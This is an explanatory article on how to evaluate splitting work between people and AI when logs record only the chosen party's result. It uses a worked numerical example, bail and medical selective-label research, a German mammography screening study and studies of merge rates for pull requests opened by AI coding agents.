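# Evaluating delegation between people and AI when only the chosen party's outcome is observed

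## What goes unseen when one party handles the item

Delegation between people and AI means splitting a stream of work so that an AI system handles part of it alone and a person handles the rest. A social media platform may use a model to moderate most posts and send a few to human moderators. A hospital may use a model to diagnose some patients while doctors see the others. Each unit of work is called an item, which can be a post, a scan, a support ticket or a coding task. The AI handles delegated items, and the person handles kept items. The allocation is the record of who handled which items, or the rule that determines it. An item the person handled counts as kept even if a model processed it first and passed it on.

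Whoever divides items between people and AI will want to know whether each item went to the right party, but the records usually don't show this. When the model rules on a post, the platform can check that ruling, but it can't know whether a moderator would have done better because no moderator ruled on the post. For posts that went to moderators, the model's ruling may also be missing. This problem is much older than AI. A doctor who prescribes one drug never sees how the same patient would have fared on another, and most methods for judging allocations come from the statistics of treatments and policies.

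### Two possible results, one on record

Statisticians state the problem in terms of potential outcomes, a framework that goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in 1974. In medicine, for example, each patient has one potential outcome for every treatment the doctor might give, including those the doctor does not give. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) applies this framework to systems in which a model can pass cases to a human expert. The treatment is the choice of who answers, and the outcome is whether the answer is correct.

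Write A for the AI's result on an item and H for the person's result, each equal to 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Let D be 1 if the item goes to the AI and 0 if the person keeps it. The log then holds

Y = D × A + (1 − D) × H.

The observed outcome Y is the AI's outcome A if the item is delegated and the person's outcome H if it is kept. The effect of the choice on a single item is the difference between H and A, but the log records only one of them for each item.

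Because the other party's outcome is unseen, a success is as ambiguous as a failure. If the AI got an item right, the person might have got it right too, in which case the choice made no difference, or perhaps only the AI could have. If the AI got it wrong, the item was misallocated if the person would have got it right. If the person would also have failed, neither choice would have produced a correct result.

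The notation assumes that A and H are fixed for each item, whatever happens to the other items. This would fail if, for example, a radiologist who handed off the routine scans had more time for the difficult ones or lost practice, because her result on a kept scan would then depend on how all the scans were allocated. Palomba and colleagues make this assumption explicitly and leave the influence of deferral on people's behaviour to later work.

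### The missing answer and the missing score

An evaluator may not have the unchosen party's answer, or may have no way to grade an answer. These two problems need very different solutions.

An image-classification experiment from 2018 shows the answer gap clearly. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) asked 154 online workers to sort 100 photographs, choosing from ten possible classes for each, and let them press a button to pass a photograph to an image-recognition model. A worker who pressed it gave no answer of her own and did not see the model's. Every photograph had a known label, so the researchers could have scored her answer if she had given one.

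Bail decisions have the opposite problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either demands cash bail or releases the arrestee on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. A risk formula produces a recommendation for every arrestee, whether or not the judge gets to see it. In 943 of the hearings the judge decided without seeing it, so both answers exist for all 943. The trouble is marking them. On the researchers' definition, the right decision depends on whether the arrestee would skip court or commit a new crime after release on a signature bond, and when the judge demands cash bail nobody observes that. (Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.)

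The judge demanded cash bail in 238 of the 943 hearings. In 89 of those, the formula recommended a signature bond, and which of the two was right cannot be determined from the court's records. In another 195 hearings, the formula recommended cash bail and the judge chose the bond, so the arrestee's later conduct can be used to determine which was right. Whether a disagreement can be scored therefore depends on which option was imposed.

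Whether this kind of score gap arises depends on the task. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish targets that depend on the decision from those that do not. A weather forecast doesn't affect the weather, so tomorrow's temperature can be used to score any forecast, including one that nobody used. Enrolling a patient in a treatment programme, however, changes both the patient's health and the cost of care. Pricing and lending decisions also affect the outcomes used to judge them. In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) give the example of microloans, where a lender's history contains the profit or loss only at the interest rate it offered. Running the AI on an old application would reveal the rate it would have proposed, but the profit at that rate would still be unknown unless it happened to be the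 rate the customer got.

Even where every item has a label, the label may be a poor measure of what people care about. Guerdan and colleagues point to models that predict the cost of medical care in place of medical need. If cost is the label, a person who judges need well can look worse than a model that predicts cost well. For some items, no correct label may be available. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), a case study on predicting neurological recovery after cardiac arrest, describes labels that nobody can know and that analysts can fill in only by making assumptions they cannot verify. A milder version of this problem occurs in rating tasks where several answers are acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proves that forcing a rater to pick one answer loses information even if the rater never errs. If the reference answer (the answer an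 evaluator treats as correct) came from such a forced choice, a party can be marked wrong for an answer the rater would also have accepted.

### How much the arrangement leaves on record

At best, an evaluator has both parties' answers and a reference answer for every item. Researchers who train systems to route work often assume this. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up as one in which the training data contain the true label and every expert's prediction for each example. Fügener and colleagues created the same conditions in another arm of their experiment. They had 146 workers classify all 100 photographs and only afterwards worked out which ones the model would have passed to them.

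Often one party's output is recorded for every item and the other's only for some. The party recorded every time is usually the AI, because running a model on one more item tends to cost little. Palomba and colleagues describe a platform that has the model's verdict on every post but a moderator's verdict only on the posts that reached a moderator. Its evaluators can compare the two on posts kept for a moderator but not on those delegated to the model. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, find the same imbalance in forecasting. If the outcome becomes public every round, the in-house model's error is always visible, while an outside expert's error is visible only when somebody paid for the expert's forecast.

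In the least informative case, the evaluator sees only the chosen party's result. Machine-learning researchers call this bandit feedback, after a gambler at a row of slot machines who learns only the payout of the machine he plays. In the version that Dang and colleagues study, when the model answers an item itself, the feedback shows whether it was right but not what the right answer was. With a yes-or-no question, this is enough to work out the right answer, since a wrong "yes" means the answer was "no". With ten classes, a wrong answer leaves nine possibilities, so an evaluator who later obtained the other party's answer might still be unable to tell whether it was right.

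People evaluating the same deployment can have different amounts of evidence. Palomba and colleagues note that a company may be reluctant to give an outside auditor the model's predictions for cases that went to humans. The company's engineers could then compare the model with the humans on those cases, while the auditor would have only the humans' results.

### An example with the full truth

An example with invented numbers shows what can be learned from each kind of evidence. There are 2,000 items, half easy and half hard, each with a correct reference answer that does not depend on who handles the item. A person decides which items to delegate to the AI. The AI is better on easy items and the person is better on hard ones.

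| Difficulty | Items | Delegated | Kept | AI right | Person right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 95% | 90% |
| Hard | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 65% | 80% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 80% | 85% |

The person delegates sensibly overall, sending most of the easy items to the AI and keeping most of the hard ones. Within each difficulty class, though, the choice is unrelated to who would be right, because the person can tell nothing about who will succeed beyond whether the item is easy or hard.

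The next table sorts the items by what would have happened under either choice. No ordinary log could produce it.

| Allocation | Both right | Only AI right | Only person right | Neither right | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Delegated | 960 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Kept | 500 | 50 | 150 | 100 | 800 |
| All | 1,460 | 140 | 240 | 160 | 2,000 |

If the log includes scores, it shows that the AI was right on 1,050 delegated items (960 plus 90) and wrong on 150, while the person was right on 650 kept items (500 plus 150) and wrong on 150. Together they got 1,700 of 2,000 right, or 85%. The log doesn't show how many of the 150 failures in each row were hopeless and how many were misallocated, or how many of the successes the other party would also have got right.

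### Four measures of the same allocation

"Was the delegation any good?" can mean at least four things, and on these numbers they have quite different answers.

One quantity is the average gain from keeping items, which is how much more often the person was right on the kept items than the AI would have been. In symbols, it is the average of H − A where D = 0. The person was right on 650 of the 800 kept items and the AI would have been right on 550, so keeping them raised accuracy on those items by 12.5 percentage points.

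The corresponding measure for delegated items is the average of A − H where D = 1. The AI was right on 1,050 of the 1,200, and the person would also have been right on 1,050. The average gain is zero because two differences cancel. The AI got 45 more right than the person would have on the 900 easy items, where it was five percentage points more accurate, and 45 fewer on the 300 hard items, where it was fifteen points less accurate.

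A manager is more likely to ask how the team's accuracy compares with giving everything to the person or everything to the AI. In the example, the team scores 85%, while the person alone would score 85% and the AI alone 80%. To get the team's lead over each, multiply the relevant average gain by the share of items it covers. The average gain on kept items is 12.5 points, and these are 40% of the total, so the team leads the AI by five points. The average gain on delegated items, the other 60%, is zero, so the team has no lead over the person.

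Palomba and colleagues prove this scaling for the case where a model passes items to a human. In their hate-speech dataset, the human labels were 1.9 percentage points more accurate than the model over the whole test set. On the roughly one post in ten that the routing score marked as most in need of a human, the gap was 29.5 points. Averaged over all posts, that raises the team's accuracy by about three points. Someone who saw only the three-point gain could easily conclude that the human reviewers hardly mattered.

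The choice of benchmark also matters, because a team can easily beat one and fall short of another. A hospital bringing a model into a process that doctors used to run alone needs the comparison with all-human work, which depends only on the delegated items. A platform adding moderators to an automated process needs the comparison with all-AI work, which depends on the kept items. Researchers often have just one of the two comparisons. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, and only 171 of them came from experiments that had also measured the AI alone. Over the full set, people with AI beat people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller subset, the combination fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever party did better alone. The papers cover many kinds of collaboration besides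 delegation, and experiments that test the AI alone may be unusual in other ways.

In the photograph experiment, for example, workers who could delegate reached 74.0% accuracy and those who could not reached 71.7%, a difference that Fügener and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. The model alone reached 77.0%.

The fourth measure is the share of misallocated items. In the example, only the person could do 90 of the delegated items, and only the AI could do 50 of the kept items, so 140 of 2,000 items, or 7%, were misallocated. Giving each of these to the other party would have raised the score from 85% to 92%, the highest possible score, because neither party can do the remaining 160 items.

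The other three measures compare averages, so they require only how often each party is right on a group of items. Misallocation also depends on whether the parties fail on the same items, which averages do not determine. Suppose the person and the AI never erred on the same delegated item, so that both were right on 900 items, only the AI on 150, and only the person on 150. Each party would still be right on 1,050, and every average in the last few paragraphs would stay the same. But the number of misallocated items would rise from 140 to 200, and the best possible score from 92% to 95%.

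Good decisions can also leave items misallocated. If the person delegated every easy item and kept every hard one, which is the best anyone could do knowing only the difficulty, the team would score 87.5%. Yet 90 items would still be misallocated, because the AI sometimes fails on an easy item that the person would have got right, and the person sometimes fails on a hard one that the AI would have got right. The 92% ceiling is available only in hindsight, and Fügener and colleagues likewise treat the equivalent figure for their photographs, 89.9%, as an upper bound. The gap between a team's score and its ceiling therefore reflects both poor choices and unpredictability.

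### What accuracy leaves out

Scoring work as right or wrong is a simplification, because a legal memo or a diagnosis can be partly correct. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) handles such work by replacing the probability of a correct answer with an expected quality between 0 and 1. The averages can still be used after this change, but to calculate the share of misallocated items, someone has to decide how much better the unchosen party's memo would need to have been for the choice to count as a mistake.

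Cost and time are a larger omission. In the example, delegation is no more accurate than leaving everything to the person, but the person handles 1,200 fewer items. If each would have taken five minutes, that saves 100 hours of work, and many organisations would call the arrangement a success for that alone. The person handles the remaining 800 items and gets 100 more right than the AI would have, which is eight items of human work for each additional correct answer.

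Research on routing includes such fees in the objective. Dang and colleagues assign a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and a loss of β/(1 + β) to a correct expert answer, where β is the fee for asking, so a fee of 0.25 gives a correct expert answer a loss of 0.2. In the forecasting problem of Montreuil and colleagues, consulting an expert and using the answer unchanged is worthwhile only when the expected reduction in error exceeds the fee. That reduction is again a difference between two parties on the same item, so an evaluation that includes fees still lacks the result of the party that wasn't chosen.

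## What ordinary usage logs can and cannot show

A typical dashboard for a mixed team reports one success rate for the items the AI handled and another for the items the person handled. In the running example, the AI was right on 1,050 of its 1,200 items (87.5%), and the person was right on 650 of 800 (81.25%). Over all 2,000 items, however, the person would get 85% right and the AI 80%. A manager who saw only the dashboard would naturally conclude, wrongly, that the AI is more accurate, and therefore that it should get more of the work.

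The two rates describe different mixes of items. Three quarters of the delegated items are easy, compared with one in eight of the kept items. On the same 1,200 delegated items the person would also have scored 87.5%, so the gap in the log splits into a part that reflects ability and a part that reflects the items:

gap in the log = (AI − person, both on delegated items) + (person on delegated items − person on kept items)

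6.25 = 0 + 6.25

The gap exists entirely because the delegated items were easier for the person. Difficulty is a confounder here, meaning it affects both who handles an item and how well it turns out. The log shows only the total, since the person's accuracy on delegated items appears in both brackets and nobody observed it.

### How skill at delegating distorts the log

Confounding gets worse as people get better at delegating. The next table keeps both parties' abilities the same as in the example and changes only how the person decides what to delegate.

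| How the person delegates | AI's rate in the log | Person's rate in the log | Team accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| By coin toss | 80% | 85% | 82.5% |
| As in the example | 87.5% | 81.25% | 85% |
| Delegates every easy item, keeps every hard one | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Foresees every result, delegates all that the AI will get right | 100% | 60% | 92% |
| Foresees every result, keeps all that the person will get right | 46.7% | 100% | 92% |

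The person's true accuracy is five points higher than the AI's in every row, but the log shows that gap only when a coin toss decides who gets each item. When the person sorts perfectly by difficulty, the AI appears 15 points better. With perfect foresight, the AI can appear 40 points better or 53 points worse, depending on who is given the items that both would get right and the items that both would get wrong. The team scores 92% either way, so an evaluator who knew the person was an excellent delegator still couldn't tell which way the log was misleading.

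In most studies a confounder has little to do with the question, but in a study of how well someone delegates, the confounder is the skill the evaluator wants to measure, namely the ability to tell which party will succeed. If the delegator has no such ability, the log is free of this confounding, but there is also no skill to measure.

### Earlier versions of the problem

Medical researchers met a version of this problem when measuring the accuracy of diagnostic tests. Doctors seldom order a biopsy for a patient whose scan looks clear, so they mostly check the diagnoses of patients with a positive result. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed the resulting error, known as verification bias, in 1983. Suppose a test flags 80 of 100 sick patients and 90 of 900 healthy ones, and doctors check everyone it flags but only a tenth of the rest. Among the patients checked, the test seems to catch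 80 of 82 sick people (98%) and clear 81 of 171 healthy ones (47%), while the true figures are 80% and 90%. Begg and Greenes corrected the error by giving more weight to the few patients checked after a negative result, which works if doctors decide whom to check using only the test result and other recorded facts.

The same gap affects training data for medical models. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, describe sepsis datasets that count a patient as healthy if the patient never had the laboratory test. If clinicians test one group less often than another, the data will understate illness in that group.

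Lenders have a similar problem because they learn whether applicants repay only if they accept them. They use the term "reject inference" for guessing how the rejected applicants would have behaved.

The general name for this problem, selective labels, comes from a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that a model trained on such data estimates how likely an outcome is among the cases people selected, when the user wants to know how likely it is among all cases. Its example is a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The researchers could observe whether a child was later placed outside the home only for reports that a worker had chosen to investigate.

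Much of this work concerns bail, where the arrestee's behavior on release is observed only if the arrestee is released. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, write the recorded outcome as Z × Y*, where Y* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if it was observed and 0 otherwise. For delegation, the recorded outcome is Y = D × A + (1 − D) × H. Every item has a recorded outcome because one of the parties handled it, but the outcome the other party would have had is not recorded.

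The team's accuracy is therefore known exactly, whereas that of the Dane County judges is not. But other comparisons are harder. A released arrestee's conduct can be used to score every prediction about that person, whether a judge or a formula made it. With delegation, an evaluator has to estimate two averages, one for all-human work and one for all-AI work, and each item in the log helps with only one of them. The missing outcomes are also easy to overlook because no cell in the log is empty.

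Bail differs most from delegation when a judge can only release or detain. Judges can also set money bail or release someone under supervision (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*). If supervision changes how the person behaves, the record shows their conduct under supervision but not what it would have been without it, and the problem looks more like delegation. Researchers have filled in some of the missing outcomes in bail data by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, but this requires that courts assign cases to judges at random.

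### What the log implies without any assumptions

An evaluator can still learn something from the logs without assuming anything about why each item went to a person or the AI. They can fill in the missing results with the worst possible values, then with the best, and report the range. The economist Charles Manski showed in 1989 how to treat selectively recorded data this way.

Take all-human accuracy in the example. The person got 650 kept items right and never attempted the 1,200 delegated ones. If the person would have failed on all of those, the total would be 650 of 2,000, or 32.5%. If the person would have succeeded on all of them, it would be 1,850 of 2,000, or 92.5%. For all-AI accuracy, the 1,050 recorded successes give a minimum of 52.5%, and adding all 800 kept items gives a maximum of 1,850 again, or 92.5%. In general,

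share kept and right ≤ all-human accuracy ≤ share kept and right + share delegated

and the formula for the AI is the same with "kept" and "delegated" swapped.

Each range is as wide as the share of items the party didn't handle, which is 60 percentage points for the person and 40 for the AI. The maximums are equal because each party has 150 recorded failures, and only recorded failures keep a maximum below 100%. More data wouldn't narrow the ranges if the proportions stayed the same, even if the log had two million items.

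The AI's lead over the person could thus be anywhere from −40 to +60 points. For any log of right and wrong answers, this range is 100 points wide and includes zero. It includes zero because the two parties might have had the same result on every item if both had attempted it, which would make them equally accurate. No log can rule this out, because it records only one party's result on each item. A log alone therefore cannot show which party is more accurate overall, no matter how many items it contains.

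Comparing the team with either party working alone is more promising, because the team's accuracy is known. Either party doing all the work could have beaten the team's 85% by at most 7.5 points. That limit isn't very reassuring, but a team that gets 98% right can't be more than two points worse than either party alone, whatever the reasons behind its allocations.

Even a weak assumption can shrink these ranges a lot. A manager who is sure that people delegate what they find easy might assume they would do at least as well on delegated items as on kept ones. All-human accuracy would then be at least 81.25%, and the range would narrow from 60 points to about 11. The assumption is true in the example, but it would be false for a team that delegates whatever its members can't do, and nobody could detect the error from the log alone.

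### Adjusting for recorded features

Most analysts want a single number and get it by comparing similar items. If the example's log includes each item's difficulty, we can split the log by difficulty as follows.

| Difficulty | AI right on delegated items | Person right on kept items |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy | 855 of 900 (95%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Hard | 195 of 300 (65%) | 560 of 700 (80%) |

Half of all items are easy and half are hard, so the analyst averages each column with equal weights. This gives the true values, 80% for the AI and 85% for the person. With many features, analysts usually estimate a propensity (the probability that an item with those features goes to the AI) and use it to weight the items. This method relies on the same assumptions.

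The method works only if every kind of item has some chance of going to each party, a condition called overlap. If the person delegated every easy item, the log would contain nothing about how people do on easy items, and reweighting could not supply that information. De-Arteaga and colleagues point to New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so there may be no record of how such defendants behave when released. They argue that the cases experts find easiest are especially likely to be missing in this way. Chang and Wiens make a related point about clinicians who order a test only when a patient's symptoms cross a threshold. Consistent delegation rules also remove overlap, and people will often become more consistent as they get better at delegating.

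The method also requires that, among items with the same recorded features, who handled an item is unrelated to how well either party would have done on it. This stronger assumption is usually called ignorability or selection on observables. The example satisfies it by construction.

Now suppose the person can also often tell which hard items the AI will get wrong and tends to keep those, so that the AI's success rate on the 700 kept hard items would be 40% instead of 65%. The log stays the same because the AI never attempted those items. The adjusted estimate of all-AI accuracy is therefore still 80%, although the true figure has fallen to 71.25%. The analyst would also still report an average gain of 12.5 points from keeping items, when the true gain is now over 34 points because the AI would have got only 375 of the 800 kept items right.

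This rules out adjustment as a way to judge delegation skill. Assuming ignorability means assuming that people know nothing useful beyond what the log records. The analyst can credit them with sorting by difficulty, because difficulty is in the data, but has assumed from the start that they have no further insight. Recording more features reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The Allegheny County data have more than 800 variables for each referral, and a worker who takes the call may still notice something that none of them captures.

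### Radiologists who chose when to use the AI

The PRAIM study of breast-cancer screening in Germany shows in unusual detail how this kind of selection arises. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each examination independently, and either could use a viewer with AI support. The viewer tagged examinations the AI classified as clearly normal, and it raised an alert if a radiologist cleared one the AI classified as highly suspicious. The researchers put an examination in the AI group if at least one radiologist had used the viewer to submit the report. This gave 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group.

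The radiologists made the final decisions, so this was AI assistance, not delegation. But the same data are missing, because each examination was read under only one arrangement, and the people being studied chose that arrangement.

While the study was running, the researchers learned that some radiologists were quickly reading the examinations the AI had tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, then switching to their usual software for the rest. They could do this because the tags appeared in the worklist before anyone opened the images. They switched because the AI viewer at first lacked synchronized zoom, which helps with suspicious cases, and because colleagues found it easier to confer when they had all used the same software. As a result, 59.4% of the AI group's examinations carried a normal tag, compared with 53.3% of the control group's. The researchers called this "severe selection bias"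 and replaced their original analysis plan.

Under the new plan, the researchers adjusted for the pair of radiologists and whether the AI had tagged the examination as normal. The tag was a proxy for the factor that mattered, whether the woman had cancer, which nobody could know in advance. This adjustment was possible only because the system had stored a prediction for every woman, including those in the control group. The researchers used overlap weighting, which gives the most weight to examinations that could easily have been read with or without the AI, and little to those from radiologists who nearly always or hardly ever used it.

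| Per 1,000 women | AI group, raw | Control, raw | AI group, adjusted | Control, adjusted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancers detected | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the difference in cancer detection, to 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Before adjustment, AI support appeared to send many more women for unnecessary tests. After adjustment, recalls were slightly lower with AI support, a difference that could be due to chance. Since the AI group had more normal-looking examinations, its higher raw recall rate probably reflects which radiologists favoured the AI viewer.

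When Eisemann and colleagues added age, screening round, breast density and the presence of a supervising radiologist to their adjustments, the detection estimate stayed at 17.6%. They also ran a placebo analysis, in which a sound method should find no effect. They found a difference of 0.8% and concluded that no confounding remained. That conclusion is too strong, because the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, and a false effect more than half the size of the 17.6% estimate is still possible.

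Some selection may also remain within the two categories. The roughly 40% of examinations without a normal tag ranged from slightly unclear to alarming. If radiologists moved the most alarming ones to the software with better zoom, the AI group would still have too few cancers and the study would understate the benefit, whereas the opposite choice would lead it to overstate the benefit. Radiologists who read the examinations tagged normal first also knew that the AI had not cleared the ones they read afterwards in the ordinary viewer, so part of the control group had some AI input. At least one author is affiliated with Vara, the vendor.

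The researchers also used these data to estimate the effect of real delegation, treating every examination tagged normal in the AI group as cleared by the AI alone. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group and recalls 15.0% lower, with 56.7% fewer examinations to read. The researchers could count the cancers this policy would have missed because radiologists had read the tagged examinations and found 20 cancers in them. Cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed would show up only in later years.

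### Pull requests written by agents and by people

Software development produces much larger public logs. On GitHub, a developer proposes a change to a project by opening a pull request, which the project's maintainers either merge or close. AI coding agents now open pull requests too, and many researchers have compared how often maintainers merge pull requests from agents and from people.

Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, collected 456,535 pull requests from five agents in the AIDev dataset. A later version has 932,791, according to *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025). To make the comparison fairer, they compared human and agent pull requests from the same popular projects. Maintainers had merged 76.8% of the human pull requests. The rate for agents ranged from 38.2% for GitHub Copilot to 65.3% for OpenAI Codex.

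Part of that gap arises because the rate counts undecided pull requests as failures. When data collection ended, about 7% of the human pull requests had been neither merged nor rejected, compared with 13% for Codex and 30% for Copilot. Among pull requests with a decision, the merge rates work out to 83% for humans, 75% for Codex and 54% for Copilot. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), which used only closed pull requests from AIDev, found rates of 82.8% for humans and 76.8% for agents. Unequal follow-up time can also affect the comparison. In the matched sample of *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), the median human pull request had 36 days to reach a decision, while the median agent pull request had 50.

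Projects also differ greatly in how readily they merge pull requests, and this can reverse a comparison just as difficulty does in the running example. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied 349,156 pull requests that changed cloud-infrastructure settings. They separated agents that openly identified themselves from "silent" ones, whose work usually arrived under a developer's name but left traces in the commits. Maintainers merged 87.4% of silent-agent pull requests and 78.9% of human ones. After adjustment for size, tool and month, the silent agents' merge rate was 6.2 points higher than the human rate, but within the same project it was 4.0 points lower. Projects where developers used silent agents merged 86.2% of human pull requests, compared with 75.6% in other projects.

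Whether a pull request is merged also depends on the developer who submits it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests from AIDev with 64 recorded features and found that attributes of the submitter were most strongly associated with merge outcomes for both humans and agents. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) controlled for the developer by matching 567 pull requests made with Claude Code to 567 that the same developers had written without it in the same projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent-assisted pull requests and 91.0% of the others.

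This is a much closer comparison, but each developer still chose which tasks to give to Claude Code. In a sample of merged pull requests, 18.8% of the agent-assisted ones involved tests, compared with 4.5% of the human ones, and refactoring and documentation were also more common in the agent-assisted group. Comparing tasks of the same type can account for some of this selection. In AIDev, for example, maintainers merged 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes and 76.5% of humans', although Codex's overall merge rate was lower. Barrak and colleagues found that the gaps within projects stayed the same after they adjusted for the type of change. But two bug fixes in the same project can differ in ways that the developer noticed but the labels don't record, and those differences may be why the developer gave one of them to the agent.

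People can also use private judgment after the agent has done its work. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) compared agent pull requests with and without a co-author line. Those with the line were merged 21.8 points less often overall, but 23.7 points more often when Codex was excluded. Codex accounted for half the data and rarely used the line. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026) warns against treating a positive association of this kind as a benefit of human help, because developers may put effort only into agent work they already think is worth merging. It concludes that a randomised experiment is needed to settle the question.

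Merging also doesn't mean the same thing for both parties. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance fixes in projects that had pull requests from both agents and humans. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' fixes and 53% of the humans', and after approval the two merged at the same rate. Much of the remaining gap in merge rates came from people merging their own work without approval. In one project, Airbyte, 152 of 162 human pull requests were merged, 136 of them by their own authors without anyone else's approval. Agents had 71 of 169 merged, nearly all after approval.

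The reviewers differ too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared reviewed pull requests in the same projects and found that humans alone had reviewed 25.2% of the human-written ones and 8.1% of the agent-written ones. Closing a pull request without merging it isn't always a failure, because some were never meant to merge. Barrak and colleagues estimate that this was true of 28.7% of the human pull requests closed without merging, against 3.4% for silent agents. In the study by Watanabe and colleagues, 45.1% of the merged Claude Code pull requests were changed further before merging, so a merge isn't always the agent's own success. Matching projects, authors and tasks can make the items more alike, but it can't correct for a score that measures different things for the person and the AI.

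## Re-running the AI on items that people kept

Replay means running the AI afterwards on an item that a person handled. If a person answered a support ticket last month, her company can give the same ticket to its AI today and read the reply the AI would have sent. This can fill in half of what an ordinary log lacks. The other half, how she would have handled the tickets the AI answered, is harder to get. The company would have to pay her to answer them, which uses up the hours that delegation saved, and she might take less care when no customer is waiting.

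In the running example, replay would show the AI getting 550 of the 800 kept items right (95 of the 100 easy items and 455 of the 700 hard ones). The person got 650 right, so keeping these items raised accuracy on them by 12.5 percentage points. Adding the AI's 1,050 recorded successes on delegated items gives 1,600 of 2,000, so the AI alone would score 80%. From the log alone, that score could be anywhere from 52.5% to 92.5%.

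The evaluator doesn't have to assume anything about why the person kept an item. If the person had kept the hard items she could tell the AI would get wrong, adjusting the log for difficulty would overstate the AI's accuracy across all items, but re-running the AI on the kept items would still give the true figure.

Replay gives both results for each kept item, so it also shows which ones were misallocated. In the original example, there were 50 such items, where the person was wrong and the AI would have been right. On another 150, the person was right and the AI would have been wrong. The person got 105 more hard items right than the AI would have, but five fewer easy ones, so she should probably delegate easy items more often. Replay can also test whether she foresees the AI's failures. The AI gets 65% of hard items right, both among those she delegated and among those she kept, which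 suggests that she can't tell which hard items it will get wrong.

Re-running the AI doesn't show how people would have done on the 1,200 delegated items. All-human accuracy could still be anywhere from 32.5% to 92.5%, so the AI could be up to 12.5 points worse than the person or up to 47.5 points better. The person might have got any number of the AI's 150 failures right, so the total number of misallocated items lies between 50 and 200 (the true figure is 140). The re-run therefore provides the comparison needed by a platform that added moderators to an automated process, but not the one needed by a hospital that brought a model into doctors' work.

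### The effect of passing an item to a person

Palomba and colleagues work out the statistics for a model that passes some items to a human expert. The first of their two scenarios is that of the content platform, which can get the model's predictions even for items that went to a moderator. (The second, for evaluators who can't get the model's predictions on those items, relies on the cutoff in the routing rule.)

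For each kept item, the evaluator calculates H − A, which is 1 if only the person was right, −1 if only the AI was right and 0 otherwise. The estimator is the average of these values. In the example, it is (150 − 50) / 800, or 12.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 16 points.

Researchers who build these systems usually report the team's lead over the model on all items, which is this effect scaled down by the share of items that went to the human. The proof is short. With n items in total, of which n₁ are kept,

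team − AI alone = (1/n) × [sum of (A − A) over delegated items + sum of (H − A) over kept items]

The first sum is zero because the team's answer to a delegated item is the AI's answer. The second sum is n₁ times the average effect, so the whole expression is n₁/n times that effect.

The formula also works in reverse. A company that won't release individual predictions could give an auditor the team's accuracy, the AI's accuracy, and the share of items that people kept. In the example, the auditor would divide the team's five-point lead over the AI by 0.4 to recover the person's 12.5-point lead on kept items. This would show the person's net lead of 100 items but not the 150 and 50 behind it, so the auditor couldn't work out how many items were misallocated.

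Palomba and colleagues tried seven routing methods on four real datasets, using annotators' stored labels as the human predictions. On the hate-speech data, the most accurate method produced these results as it passed on more posts:

| Share of posts passed to the human (approximate) | Human's lead over the model on those posts | Team accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29.5 points | 90.8% |
| 20% | 23.2 points | 92.3% |
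| 30% | 17.2 points | 93.0% |
| 50% | 9.1 points | 92.4% |
| 100% | 3.1 points | 90.8% |

(The paper's text gives 1.9 points for the last row, but 3.1 better fits its accuracies of 90.8% for the human and 87.8% for the model.) The average effect is largest when the method passes on only the posts where it predicts the human will help most. But the team does best when about 30% of posts go to people, so an organisation maximising the average effect would send them too few.

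On CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs in ten classes, the human was about two percentage points more accurate than the model overall, but about 27 points more accurate on the tenth of photographs that the best method passed to the human. The team reached 97.8% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for the human alone and 93.9% for the model alone.

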